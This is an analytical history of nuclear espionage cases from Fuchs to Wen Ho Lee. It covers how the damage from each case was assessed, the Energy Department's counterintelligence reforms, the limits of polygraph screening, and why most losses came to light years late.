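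One of the defence's experts, John Richter, a veteran weapon designer from Los Alamos, testified in August 2000 that about 99 per cent of the information was already public. He and Younger may have disagreed less than this suggests. The physics in a program can be public even when the working program, tested against real explosions, is not. Younger had also added the condition that the files would need someone who knew how to use them. A state with its own designers and test results could have used the files most easily, but it would also have had the least need for them.

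The classification of the files was also disputed. The indictment described their contents as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data. Lee's lawyers replied that the laboratory had assigned those classifications only after his dismissal. When he copied the files, they said, the laboratory was handling them as "protect as restricted data", a looser category for large amounts of computer output that nobody had reviewed in detail. The earlier label was relevant to what Lee had known and intended, though it did not make the contents public. But he had to remove markings to get the files past Machine C, which is strong evidence that he knew they did not belong on the open network.

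The government's behaviour is hard to reconcile with its most alarming claims. It knew about the tapes in March 1999 but did not arrest Lee until December, and it never sought to monitor his communications in between. The subcommittee pointed out both facts but still concluded that prosecutors had been right to call the files extremely sensitive. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him, unlawfully retaining national defence information. The judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologised to him.

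## Reconstructing what was lost

Investigators used logs at Los Alamos to establish which files Wen Ho Lee had copied. A damage assessment also requires knowing whether anyone else received the files and what any recipient gained from them.

Assessors usually begin with everything a suspect could have read, which they work out from the records of the secrets' owner and from the suspect's colleagues. They then narrow the list to what he passed on, using a confession, foreign documents or computer logs. Last, they ask what the rival did with the information and how long it would have needed to find it out alone. The evidence tends to get scarcer with each step, because the owner knows who had access, but only the spy and his handlers know what he passed on, and only the rival's scientists know what they used.

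For a single secret, an assessor can set out the reasoning as a product:

expected time saved = chance that the spy passed it on × chance that the rival used it × time the rival would otherwise have spent on it

Suppose a physicist had access to a report that took his own laboratory three years to produce. There is a 50 per cent chance that he passed it on and, if he did, a 40 per cent chance that the rival's designers used it. They were already working on the problem and would have solved it in another year. The expected saving is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 year, or about ten weeks. An assessor who assumes that the physicist passed on the report and the designers used it, and who ignores the progress they would have made alone, will estimate a saving of three years, which is fifteen times as large. Assessors made all of these mistakes in the nuclear cases.

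### What Fuchs admitted

Klaus Fuchs, whom the Venona telegrams had exposed, had access to almost everything. FBI agents asked his former colleagues what he would have known. One colleague, Karl Cohen, had worked on uranium separation at Columbia University. He said he had met Fuchs often in early 1944 and regarded himself as Fuchs's American counterpart.

Investigators depended mainly on Fuchs himself to find out how much of this he had passed on. In an extract published in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on the bomb was going on. He was also reluctant to reveal anything that might identify his intermediaries. Michael Perrin, a British official with the technical knowledge to follow the answers, questioned him in January and March 1950. Robert Lamphere and another FBI official questioned him in London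 from 20 May to 2 June. Fuchs told them essentially what he had told the British, with some elaboration, and signed two statements.

Lamphere recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that Fuchs would answer a question and go no further, and that he had never met anyone else who did this. Fuchs could therefore leave out anything his questioners didn't think to ask about. Lamphere thought that Fuchs had lied only to protect his sister, though he might have held back other things.

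A telegram of 10 April 1945, quoted in *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010), shows that Moscow understood Fuchs's information well enough to point out which part was new to it and ask follow-up questions. Moscow told its New York office that the information was "of great value". The American government did not begin publishing such telegrams until 1995. Some people had doubted that Fuchs managed to pass on much at all. Time's *Problem in Security*, published a year into his sentence, argued that such abstract knowledge was hard to convey even between qualified scientists who met often.

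In June 1951 a member of the British Parliament asked for an official British edition of a new American report on the atomic spies. Prime Minister Clement Attlee was wary of a similar request for a statement of what the spies had known, according to Hansard (1951), the record of parliamentary debates. He said Britain could only imagine what the Soviet Union knew, "because we cannot know".

### The congressional estimate of 1951

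The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compiled *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) for members of Congress. About 200,000 people had worked on the wartime project, but the staff thought only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. They assessed Fuchs, Alan Nunn May, David Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo. Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, had worked on reactors in Canada and disappeared into the Soviet bloc with his family in September 1950.

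The staff concluded that the four had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. They ranked Pontecorvo second only to Fuchs, although they had no proof that he had spied before he fled. They argued that the lack of proof made no difference, because the Soviet Union now had everything he knew. That was a sensible assumption about the future, but a poor guide to how much he had already helped. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, a year before he fled, so nothing he took with him could have hastened it.

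The staff more openly treated everything May had access to as lost. May had admitted writing a report on atomic energy as he knew it, but said that most of it was soon published. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy replied that he had known far more than anyone had published even by 1951, and concluded that one of his statements must be a lie. It thought it prudent to assume that he had told Moscow nearly everything important. But May could have written a general report without including everything he knew. The correction came 23 years later, in 1974, when Margaret Gowing and Lorna Arnold, the official historians of the British programme, wrote that he had had no contact with weapon information. Dombey, who cites them, considers May's uranium samples useful but hardly of major importance.

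The staff reasoned better about Greenglass, because they looked at how the Soviets had treated him. When the courier Harry Gold offered to visit him a second time, Gold's superior said it was not worthwhile. A Soviet official had asked Greenglass for a formula, but he did not know enough science to supply it, and after the war his contacts urged him to study science. The staff inferred that Moscow had found his sketches of limited use, and they ranked him last.

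They did not include Theodore Hall, whom FBI agents had questioned the month before. Hall may therefore have also given Moscow some of the information they credited to Fuchs and Greenglass, and he may have done so first.

### How much time the spies saved

Published estimates for the atomic bomb vary widely, partly because they do not all measure the same thing:

| Who made the estimate | Whose help it covers | Time saved |
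|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's colleagues at Los Alamos, as reported by William Laurence of the *New York Times* | Fuchs | At least 1 year |
| Laurence himself | Fuchs | At least 3 years, possibly 10 |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass | At least 18 months |
| Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews, 1990 | Fuchs | 1 or perhaps 2 years |
| David Holloway, 1994 | Soviet espionage | Months or even years |

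Laurence had visited Los Alamos during the war, but he did not show how he reached his estimate of ten years. The committee's staff reasoned from the reverse case. They thought that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. But a country cannot build a bomb from a design until it has the materials. Suppose that a programme needs five years to design a bomb alone, or two years with stolen papers, and four years to produce the plutonium. If both jobs start together, the papers save three years of design work but make the bomb ready only one year sooner, after four years instead of five, because the plutonium still takes four years.

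The Soviet Union had to find its materials, and Fuchs could do nothing to speed that up. It brought uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prisoners to mine deposits in Central Asia, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The committee's staff also stressed that Fuchs had betrayed the theory behind Oak Ridge's method of enriching uranium. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so that information could have helped only with later weapons.

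Holloway's lower and vaguer estimate rests on better evidence, because he could interview Soviet scientists and read what they had written at the time. According to a summary of his findings (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995), Fuchs supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, wrote that intelligence had provided very important guidelines. Kurchatov then followed the same route as the Manhattan Project. This is good evidence that he used what the spies sent, but it cannot show exactly when his physicists would have finished without it.

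### The hydrogen bomb

Fuchs had also attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, and some American officials feared that he had given the Soviet Union a head start on that weapon too. In the early 1950s Foster, then acting defence secretary, argued in a memorandum titled *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the United States could only assume that the Russians "may be as far along as we are". This assumption was a reason to work faster, but little evidence supported it, since the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before a test in August 1953.

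The physicist Hans Bethe, who had been Fuchs's superior at Los Alamos, assessed how useful Fuchs's information would have been to the Russians. In a top secret memorandum of May 1952, he explained that calculations made in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong, so if the Russians had relied on Fuchs, they must have failed in the same way. In his covering letter, he wrote that Americans could only be happy about the effort the Russians would have wasted. Edward Teller, who had led the early American work, disagreed. He thought the old ideas could have led to better ones, and feared that Fuchs had also revealed a principle, discussed at the 1946 conference, that became central to the successful American design of 1951.

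Soviet records later supported both men. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes a study by German Goncharov, a Russian weapon scientist who had used the Russian Presidential Archive. Fuchs had passed on the principle that worried Teller, although he had told the FBI he had not. But Soviet scientists did not see its importance in the late 1940s, and neither did the Americans until 1951. The Soviets kept trying to make the failed early design work until the beginning of 1954. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, was an original Soviet design, though it somewhat resembled one of Teller's ideas.

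Foreign scholars cannot use the archive to check Goncharov. He was also on one side of a bitter Russian dispute over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for Soviet weapons, but his findings did not all favour the scientists. He found that intelligence from the United States had first prompted Soviet interest in hydrogen bombs, and that Fuchs's information made the work more urgent. Fuchs therefore did some damage even though his design did not work.

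Within about two years of Fuchs's confession, Bethe had corrected the assumption about the use of the stolen ideas by testing them against newer American calculations. The correction reached the public much later. Hirsch and Mathews requested Bethe's memorandum in 1984 and used a partly declassified copy in *The H-Bomb* (1990). The Soviet evidence appeared 44 years after Bethe wrote the memorandum.

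Hirsch and Mathews also suggested another source for the Soviet bomb, the fallout from the first American hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Bethe thought this was probably right, because a competent laboratory could have learned the crucial principle from the debris. Hirsch and Mathews added that nobody knew whether the Soviets had done so. According to Holloway, Goncharov's evidence is that the Soviets learned nothing of interest from that test.

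### What China gained

The Cox committee drew its own conclusions about what China had gained from espionage before anyone had done a comprehensive damage assessment. Its secret report of December 1998 recommended that the government carry one out. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave the job to Robert Walpole, an intelligence officer who specialised in nuclear programmes. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) describes a team drawn from the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the weapons laboratories. Walpole told its members to separate what they knew, what they did not know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they were speculating about.

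The agencies released their main findings on 21 April 1999, and the committee published its declassified report about a month later. Reports by the Congressional Research Service allow a comparison:

| | Intelligence agencies | Cox committee |
|---|---|---|
| What China obtained | Basic design information on several re-entry vehicles, including the one for the W88, and design concepts including those of the neutron bomb | Secret information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles |
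| How complete it was | Unknown; China may or may not have had blueprints | Design information "on a par with our own" |
| How China used it | More likely to inform its own designs than to copy American ones | To help build and test its next generation of warheads |
| Effect on deployed weapons | None apparent so far | Likely to come with new missiles, perhaps from 2002 |

Both concluded that China had obtained secrets about the W88 and the neutron bomb by spying, and that these had sped up its weapons work, although the agencies qualified the second conclusion with "probably". Neither thought that China had yet deployed a weapon based on what it had taken.

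They disagreed most about how much China had. A country can hold secret facts about a warhead without being able to build it, and the agencies could not tell whether China had any drawings. John Spratt, the committee member who had criticised its evidence, called the report's phrase "on a par with our own" a "reach". He said that China had tested a "W88 derivative", but did not say that it had replicated the W88. Elsewhere in its report, the committee conceded that it was hard to judge how far the stolen information had helped because so much was unknown.

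President Clinton looked instead at deployed weapons. On 7 April he said that China had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, compared with more than 6,000 American ones, and had increased its deployed threat only marginally in 15 years. This could be true even if the committee was right about the designs. China had not yet put its newer warheads on missiles, so a count of deployed weapons would miss most of the gain from any recent theft.

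Some people suspected that the agencies would play down the damage to protect Clinton's policy towards China, so Tenet had a panel led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, review the assessment. The panel agreed with it but also warned that the intelligence agencies had "too little depth". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board agreed with the assessment too, rejecting both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. These reviews make it seem less likely that political pressure shaped the assessment, but they add less to the evidence for its findings because the reviewers largely judged the same material.

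The agencies were more careful than the committee about what China could have done alone, and declined to say how much China's own research had contributed. The committee had described a sudden leap in the Chinese programme. Ray's history of the programme corrected that account 16 years later, in 2015, though it could not rule out help from stolen secrets.

A secret may give a rival only a temporary advantage, even if the rival could not have worked it out for itself. In January 1985 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, told Chinese weapon scientists about secret research that used lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the energy secretary declassified the information about the laser device in 1993. China therefore had that part of the secret at most eight years before everyone else. Lee admitted the disclosure in 1997.

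### Ten tapes and no known reader

The logs in Wen Ho Lee's case listed the files, so investigators did not have to rely on his memory or honesty, as they had relied on Fuchs's. But they did not know whether anyone had received the seven missing tapes.

The chance that he passed the files on, which is one factor in the product used above, could therefore be anything from zero to one. The missing tapes did no damage if he threw them away, as he said he did, but the damage could have been severe if a weapons programme received them. The experts who testified in court could estimate only what the files would have been worth to someone who had them.

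China would certainly have wanted the files, but that is not evidence that it received them. Before the FBI discovered the transfers, the Cox committee had judged that China probably had only a modest set of its own weapon design programs, and that American programs, run on the powerful computers China had already imported, could reduce its need for nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the investigation also raised questions about whether Taiwan was involved. Taiwan had no nuclear weapons and no test results to compare with the programs, so it would have required a separate estimate.

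No later evidence has settled the matter as the Russian archive did for Fuchs. A foreign document might settle it by quoting from the files, as the walk-in's chart quoted the W88 figures, but even that might not lead back to Lee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Cox committee had reported, months before anyone knew about Lee's tapes, that China possessed some American computer codes.

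## The Energy Department's reforms after 1998 and whether detection improved

The W88 case, and later the discovery of Wen Ho Lee's tapes, led the American government to change how it looked for spies at the weapons laboratories. Most of the changes could help it learn of a loss or find out who was responsible more quickly, but none dealt with judging what the other side had gained.

| Change | Date | What it could speed up |
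|---|---|---|
| Presidential Decision Directive 61 | February 1998 | Learning of a loss; attribution |
| Polygraph screening | March 1999 | Learning of a loss |
| Closer monitoring of computers | From May 1999 | Learning of a loss; establishing what the thief took |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | March 2000 | Passing on a warning and acting on it |
| Counterintelligence Reform Act | December 2000 | Attribution |

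### Directive 61

In April 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh gave the new energy secretary, Federico Peña, a highly critical report on the department's counterintelligence. In July department officials briefed the president's national security adviser on the suspected Chinese espionage, and he ordered a review by an interagency board. The board reported in September that investigators had documented serious problems for at least ten years and that the department had acted on few of their recommendations. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, several officials wanted an order from the president because they expected the department's staff to ignore one from the secretary.

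Clinton signed Directive 61 on 11 February 1998. It moved counterintelligence from the department's intelligence office, which had run the W88 inquiry, to a new office under a senior FBI official. The official had direct access to the energy secretary and the heads of the FBI and CIA. Counterintelligence officers at the laboratories gained direct access to the laboratory directors, and the department's security staff had to tell the new office promptly about any sign of spying. Until then, some of the laboratories' counterintelligence officers had worked part-time, with little experience and tiny budgets.

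In the W88 case, the FBI misunderstood what the department's experts had found, and nobody corrected the mistake for more than three years. An FBI official running the department's side would have made such a misunderstanding less likely. But the new office could learn of a loss sooner only if someone at a laboratory noticed something and reported it.

The directive gave the department 120 days to report on what it had done. The department took 275, partly because Peña resigned that summer and his successor, Bill Richardson, did not take office until August. The laboratories received their instructions on 4 March 1999, four days before Los Alamos dismissed Lee. The advisory board also blamed deliberate resistance, since some officials had refused to help, saying "It won't work."

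### The advisory board and the new agency

Warren Rudman, a former senator, led the advisory board's review of the laboratories in the spring of 1999. He and three colleagues concluded that the department could not reform itself, mainly because earlier reforms had lapsed when the people behind them left. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years. One secretary's task force proposed reforms in December 1990, but they had little effect after the next administration took office. A deputy secretary drew up another list in 1996, and his successors dropped it. The board liked many of Richardson's measures but doubted that they would outlast him.

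The board also thought that too many people shared responsibility for the laboratories. Sandia, for example, answered to a local office of about 55 federal employees, which was part of an office of about 1,300 in Albuquerque. Several headquarters offices in Washington also monitored its contracts. The board proposed moving the weapons work into a new agency, either fully independent or semi-autonomous within the department.

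On 22 June 1999 four Senate committees held a joint hearing on the report. Frank Murkowski, one of the chairmen, said that the country might need 10 to 20 years to learn the full extent of the harm, and that he and two other senators would offer an amendment to an intelligence spending bill to carry out the board's proposals (U.S. Senate, *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE*, 2000). Congress chose a semi-autonomous agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which began work in March 2000.

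Reorganising a department may reduce the number of officials a warning has to pass through, although it does not itself reveal a theft. Even this limited benefit was in doubt at first, because some senior officials held parallel posts in the department and the new agency. The Arms Control Association reported that this "dual-hatting" was still disputed that summer.

### Watching the computers

In 1986 the department's inspectors warned that a user at one weapons laboratory could "deliberately declassify a classified file without detection" and move it to the open side of the computer system. Lee's earliest known transfers, seven years later, used nearly the same method.

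After the FBI found Lee's files, Richardson shut down the classified computers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia for several weeks. In May 1999 he announced continual monitoring for improper use, new controls on tapes and removable drives, and warning banners on every computer. He also planned to ask Congress for $50 million over two years. The banners were cheap but important, since the FBI had put off searching Lee's computer partly because it believed the computer had no banner.

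Good monitoring could help investigators both detect a transfer and identify the files taken, because a log can record both. But in June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that an employee could still copy secret weapon data to a tape, put it in a pocket and walk out. One laboratory had been told to monitor its outgoing e-mail but was checking only the messages, not the attachments. Officials at another site had at first refused to fix a weakness because the warning about it was "just the allegation that it is possible".

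More monitoring would have produced more alerts. NADIR, the Los Alamos monitoring system, had flagged Lee in 1993, but its only investigator had too many other names to check. Richardson's measures could shorten the delay in detection only if the laboratories also hired enough people to investigate the alerts.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

Until March 1999 the department used the polygraph only to investigate specific events. It then began screening employees who were not under suspicion, starting with about 800 in its most sensitive programmes. It hoped to deter leaks and to detect early any that occurred. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Congress extended the programme to 13,000 people that autumn and widened it again the next year, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought testing 800 would be enough. The department's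 estimate of the number covered eventually passed 20,000.

The examiners asked about six subjects, including sabotage, espionage and unauthorised contact with foreigners. They measured breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse while the employee answered yes or no. An examination that raised no problems took about two and a half hours.

The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether such screening worked. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies. Examiners can choose how suspicious a chart must look before they fail someone, and the council compared a sensitive setting with a strict one. The last row of this table follows from its figures:

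| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |

On the sensitive setting, only 16 per cent of loyal employees fail, but loyal employees outnumber spies 999 to one, so nearly everyone who fails is loyal. One investigator who needed two weeks to clear each person would take more than sixty years to clear them all. On the strict setting, investigators could check everyone who failed, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

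The council thought a real polygraph would do worse than this. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. A question such as whether someone has ever disclosed secrets is harder to answer clearly than whether he took a certain file home yesterday. A trained spy might also learn to control the reactions the machine measures.

The American Polygraph Association was more optimistic, citing 80 research projects with accuracy rates between 80 and 98 per cent. But even a test that classified 98 per cent of both spies and loyal employees correctly would fail about 200 loyal people along with the ten spies. The dispute over accuracy therefore matters less than it seems, because spies are so rare that a very good test would mostly flag innocent people.

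The same test is more useful once investigators know of a loss and have a short list of suspects. Suppose that exactly one of twenty people leaked a document, and the examiners use the sensitive setting. On average, about three of the nineteen innocent people will fail, and the guilty one has an 80 per cent chance of failing. Someone who fails has about a 21 per cent chance of being the source, compared with 5 per cent before the test. That is far from proof, but it could help investigators decide whom to look at first. The polygraph was better suited to identifying the source of a known leak than to providing the early warning the department wanted.

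The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might deter some spies and frighten others into confessing. It also warned that people who trusted the test too much might relax other precautions. In the Lee case, a report that he had passed had almost ended the investigation. The chairman of the council's committee, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, called the polygraph "a blunt instrument" in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

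At a U.S. Senate hearing, a speaker estimated that giving polygraph tests to 20,000 employees would subject about 3,000 innocent people to further review. In October 2006 the Energy Department ended routine screening and cut the number of people covered to between 2,000 and 2,500. It now required a specific reason for each test, such as signs of an unreported foreign contact, but random selection was one of the permitted reasons, so employees who had done nothing suspicious could still be tested. The rule was still in force in February 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service.

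### The Act of 2000

Congress wrote the Counterintelligence Reform Act largely in response to the Lee case. It became law on 27 December 2000 as part of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for FY 2001* (2000), and several of its provisions correspond to particular mistakes:

| What went wrong | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| In 1997 Justice Department lawyers refused the FBI's request for surveillance, and an appeal to the attorney general ended with another official's review. | If the FBI director asks in writing, the attorney general must review the application personally. A refusal must state in writing what changes, if any, would make it acceptable. |
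| The lawyers gave little weight to Lee's older activities. | A judge may consider a suspect's past activities. |
| The Energy Department had Lee polygraphed in the middle of an FBI investigation. | An agency must consult the FBI before it tests or questions an employee under full investigation for espionage. |

The provision letting judges consider past activities may have changed little in practice. Officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that judges could already do this, and the committee agreed. It explained in its *Report to Accompany S. 2089, the Counterintelligence Reform Act of 2000* (2000) that it wanted to make the rule explicit for future agents, lawyers and judges. The committee also thought the Justice Department's lawyers were slow mainly because of restrictions they had invented themselves, so it doubted that extra money for them would do much good.

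Another provision covers whether to leave a suspected spy in his job. Investigators often want him to stay because he may lead them to more evidence, but he can take more secrets in the meantime. The Act requires the FBI to explain in writing how the employing agency's actions might affect the investigation, and lets that agency decide whether he stays.

Under the Act, an approved surveillance application in 1997 might have led agents to Lee's archives on the open network two years earlier, but it could not have prevented the copying to tape. Lee made the last tape in April 1997, and the FBI did not apply until June. Somebody had also crossed his office computer off the list of targets. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) is therefore too optimistic about the tapes when it argues that surveillance could have detected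 and halted Lee's downloading that year.

All these provisions apply after investigators have a suspect. They could not have helped the government notice that China had the W88 figures, and they would not have corrected the false account of the loss in the FBI's application.

### Two hard drives behind a copier

The first serious test of the reforms came before Congress had passed the Act. On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, members of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear accidents and terrorist threats, went to secure two computer hard drives and could not find them. The drives contained technical information on American and Russian weapons and belonged in a vault in X Division, where Lee had worked.

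According to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000), 26 members of the team could enter the vault freely. After discovering that the hard drives were missing, the team waited nearly three weeks before telling the laboratory's director, John Browne. Senior officials at the Energy Department learned of the loss on 31 May, 24 days after the discovery. On 16 June investigators found the drives behind a copying machine in X Division. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that searchers had already searched the room repeatedly.

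The FBI suspected that the drives had been missing since 28 March, which would mean that nobody noticed for 40 days. Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000) reports that the last full inventory of the team's equipment was in January.

Forty days is much shorter than the nearly six years between Lee's first known transfers and their discovery. But the missing drives should have been about the easiest loss to notice, because they left an empty space, while Lee's copying left the original files in place. Even then, it was a fire that prompted the check that revealed the loss. The case therefore does not show that the laboratory had become better at detecting copying.

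After 7 May the team knew the drives were missing and did not report it, so the delay from then on had nothing to do with technology. One official told the *Los Angeles Times* that whoever had the drives was probably afraid to come forward amid all the attention and left them behind the copier. If that is right, the pressure for better security may have made this loss harder to resolve. A year earlier, the advisory board had recommended that carelessness with nuclear secrets be among the most severely punished failings. Severe penalties may make people more careful, but they also give anyone who has lost something a reason to hide it.

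Recovering the drives did not settle whether anyone had copied them. Browne said new limits on moving large files had made copying at the laboratory impossible, but he conceded that one of the 26 could have taken the drives home and copied them there. The FBI closed its investigation after seven months. IT World Canada reported that the bureau had found no evidence of espionage and no sign that the information had leaked, but could not establish who was responsible.

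### Why few known cases can mislead

If few thefts come to light after a reform, the laboratories may be losing fewer secrets, or they may be detecting a smaller share of thefts. Ten thefts that each have a one in ten chance of discovery will produce one known case on average, the same number as a single theft that is certain to be discovered.

The most recent years also tend to look safest, because thefts from those years have had the least time to be discovered. If the walk-in's document dated from 1988, China had the W88 figures by then, but a count of known losses made in 1994 would not have included them. Better detection can temporarily make the record look worse. The FBI's discovery of Lee's tapes in 1999 added to the department's embarrassment that year, although he had made all of them by 1997.

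The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in 1999 that the hard evidence pointed to only sporadic penetrations of the laboratories by foreign intelligence services, but that large amounts of secret information might still have been lost over the years.

The department had a similar problem even with nuclear material, which it could weigh. Over the fifty years to 1994, the gap between its records and what it could find grew to 6,174 pounds. Officials had long attributed such gaps mostly to imprecise instruments and to residue left in machinery and wiping cloths. Critics replied that a thief who took a little in each measuring period could stay within the margin of error.

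One way to tell better security from poorer detection is to stage thefts and count how many the monitors catch. Security officers at Los Alamos had tested NADIR this way by breaking into the network themselves. If officers secretly copied twenty protected files and the monitors noticed five, the detection rate would be about 25 per cent, and each known theft would suggest about three more that nobody had found. The true number of undetected thefts would probably be higher, because a real spy has more reason than a security officer to avoid being caught.

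## Why most losses surfaced years late

In eight of the ten nuclear cases below, the government that owned the secrets took about five years or more to learn of the loss. The exceptions are Alan Nunn May's reports to the GRU and the W70 warhead design, whose theft the Cox committee said the government discovered within months.

| Case | Loss | Owner learned of it | Source identified | Public learned | Route |
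|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | From early 1945 | September 1945 | September 1945 | 1946 | Defector |
| Klaus Fuchs | From 1941 | 1947 | 1949 | 1950 | Decrypted telegrams |
| Theodore Hall | From October 1944 | 1949 or 1950 | 1949 or 1950 | 1995 | Decrypted telegrams |
| George Koval | 1944 to 1946 | 1954 or soon after | 1954 or soon after | 2007 | FBI inquiry into someone else |
| Oscar Seborer | 1944 to 1946 | 1955 | 1955 | 2019 | Informant among American communists |
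| Melita Norwood | 1940s | 1992 | 1992 | 1999 | Notes from KGB files |
| W70 design | Late 1970s | Several months later | Suspect never charged | 1990 | Not disclosed |
| W88 information | By 1988, if the document's date is right | 1995 | Never, publicly | January 1999 | Walk-in's document |
| Peter Lee | January 1985 | By August 1997 | Suspected from 1991, confessed October 1997 | December 1997 | Surveillance and confession |
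| Wen Ho Lee's transfers (no known recipient) | 1993 to 1997 | March 1999 | March 1999 | Spring 1999 | Computer logs |

The dates of loss are the least reliable. The date for the W88 comes from a document that Chinese intelligence may have supplied, and the date for Peter Lee depends on what he chose to admit.

### Peter Lee: a suspect before a known loss

Peter Lee was a physicist who worked at Livermore from 1976 to 1984 and then moved to Los Alamos. On 9 January 1985, during a visit to China, he met a Chinese weapon scientist, Chen Nengkuan, in a Beijing hotel room. According to *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee And Dr. Peter Lee* (Specter, 2001), Chen said that his questions were classified but that Lee could answer by moving his head. Chen drew a device used in laser experiments that imitate nuclear explosions, and Lee answered his questions about it. The next day Lee spent two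 hours with a group that included Yu Min, the leading theorist of China's small warheads. Lee drew diagrams, gave figures and described problems in American simulation research.

Los Alamos could not have noticed this from its own records, because a conversation in Beijing left no missing paper and no copied file.

The FBI's Los Angeles office opened a preliminary inquiry into Peter Lee in April 1991, according to sworn testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Peter Lee Case* (2001). The witness said only that it was based on "sensitive information". The office began a full investigation in March 1993 and electronic surveillance in February 1994. The Congressional Research Service dates the start of the investigation to 1990. A newspaper article, *Reports Show Scientist Gave U.S. Radar Secrets to China*, cites officials who said agents had watched Lee since the early 1980s. If they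 were right, the FBI was already interested in him when he met Chen. The sworn testimony is better evidence than the unnamed officials' account, though it covers only the Los Angeles case.

By 1991 Lee was working for TRW, a defence contractor, where he studied whether radar could detect submerged submarines. In May 1997 he lectured on this research in two Chinese cities, but told TRW he had taken a holiday at his own expense. FBI agents, who had known about the trip beforehand, questioned him in June and concluded that he was lying. In August he admitted lying about the lectures but still said he had paid for the trip himself.

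On 25 August Lee e-mailed a Chinese official to ask for receipts showing that he had paid in cash. He gave the receipts to the FBI on 3 September. Agents had been monitoring his e-mails and telephone calls, and concluded that the receipts were false. The surveillance order expired the same day and nobody renewed it. An FBI witness said that Justice Department lawyers had considered the recent evidence stale, but their office disputed this.

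By August the FBI had heard an allegation that Lee had helped China's nuclear programme in the early 1980s. On 7 October agents gave him a polygraph test and told him he had failed. He then confessed on videotape to the 1985 meetings and the 1997 lectures, giving dates, places and names, and said he had wanted to help China because it was "such a poor country". Daniel Sayner, who oversaw the investigation, told the senators, "We weren't expecting to get all the information that we did".

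Lee pleaded guilty that December to attempting to pass on defence information in 1985 and to making a false statement about the 1997 trip. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine. Energy Department officials suspected he had admitted some disclosures to keep investigators from finding worse ones. He failed another polygraph in February 1998, and Sayner said the interviews after the plea had produced nothing valuable. The earliest disclosure Lee admitted, in January 1985, may therefore not have been his first.

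The two disclosures allow an unusual comparison because the same man made both in much the same way. The FBI took more than twelve years to get a confession about the first and five months to get one about the second. Agents were already listening when he came home in 1997, but only because of the 1991 tip, and they did not prevent the lectures. Officials also disagreed about whether the submarine material was still secret.

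Information about the investigation may have leaked too. The agent who supervised it, James J. Smith, was having an affair with Katrina Leung, the informant who had allegedly told China about the W70 inquiry. According to the Congressional Research Service, investigators reportedly found in her house a telephone list connected with the Peter Lee case. The authorities never charged her with passing documents to China, and another FBI agent said in 2003 that there was no evidence of compromises beyond those in the charges against Smith and Leung.

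### Four kinds of waiting

Four kinds of delay can separate a theft from its exposure. At first the owner has no trace of the theft. Then it may have a trace that nobody can read, such as an encrypted telegram. Even after someone reads it, investigators may be unable to connect it to a person. Finally, they may know who was responsible but keep it secret or fail to act.

Evidence of espionage cannot expose a loss until the country that was spied on obtains it. Vasili Mitrokhin copied information from the KGB's file on Norwood, but MI5 could not use it until he brought his notes to Britain.

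These are rough lengths for the cases with enough public evidence:

| Case | No trace available | Trace unreadable | Loss and person not connected | Kept secret or not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 7 months | None | None | 5 or 6 months |
| Fuchs | Over 2 years | 3 years | 2 years | A few months |
| Hall | Weeks | 5 years | None | 45 years |
| Seborer | 10 years | None | Under a year | 64 years |
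| W88 | 7 years | None | Over 30 years so far | Not reached |
| Peter Lee | 6 years | None | 6 years | 2 months |
| Wen Ho Lee | None | None | None | Nearly 6 years |

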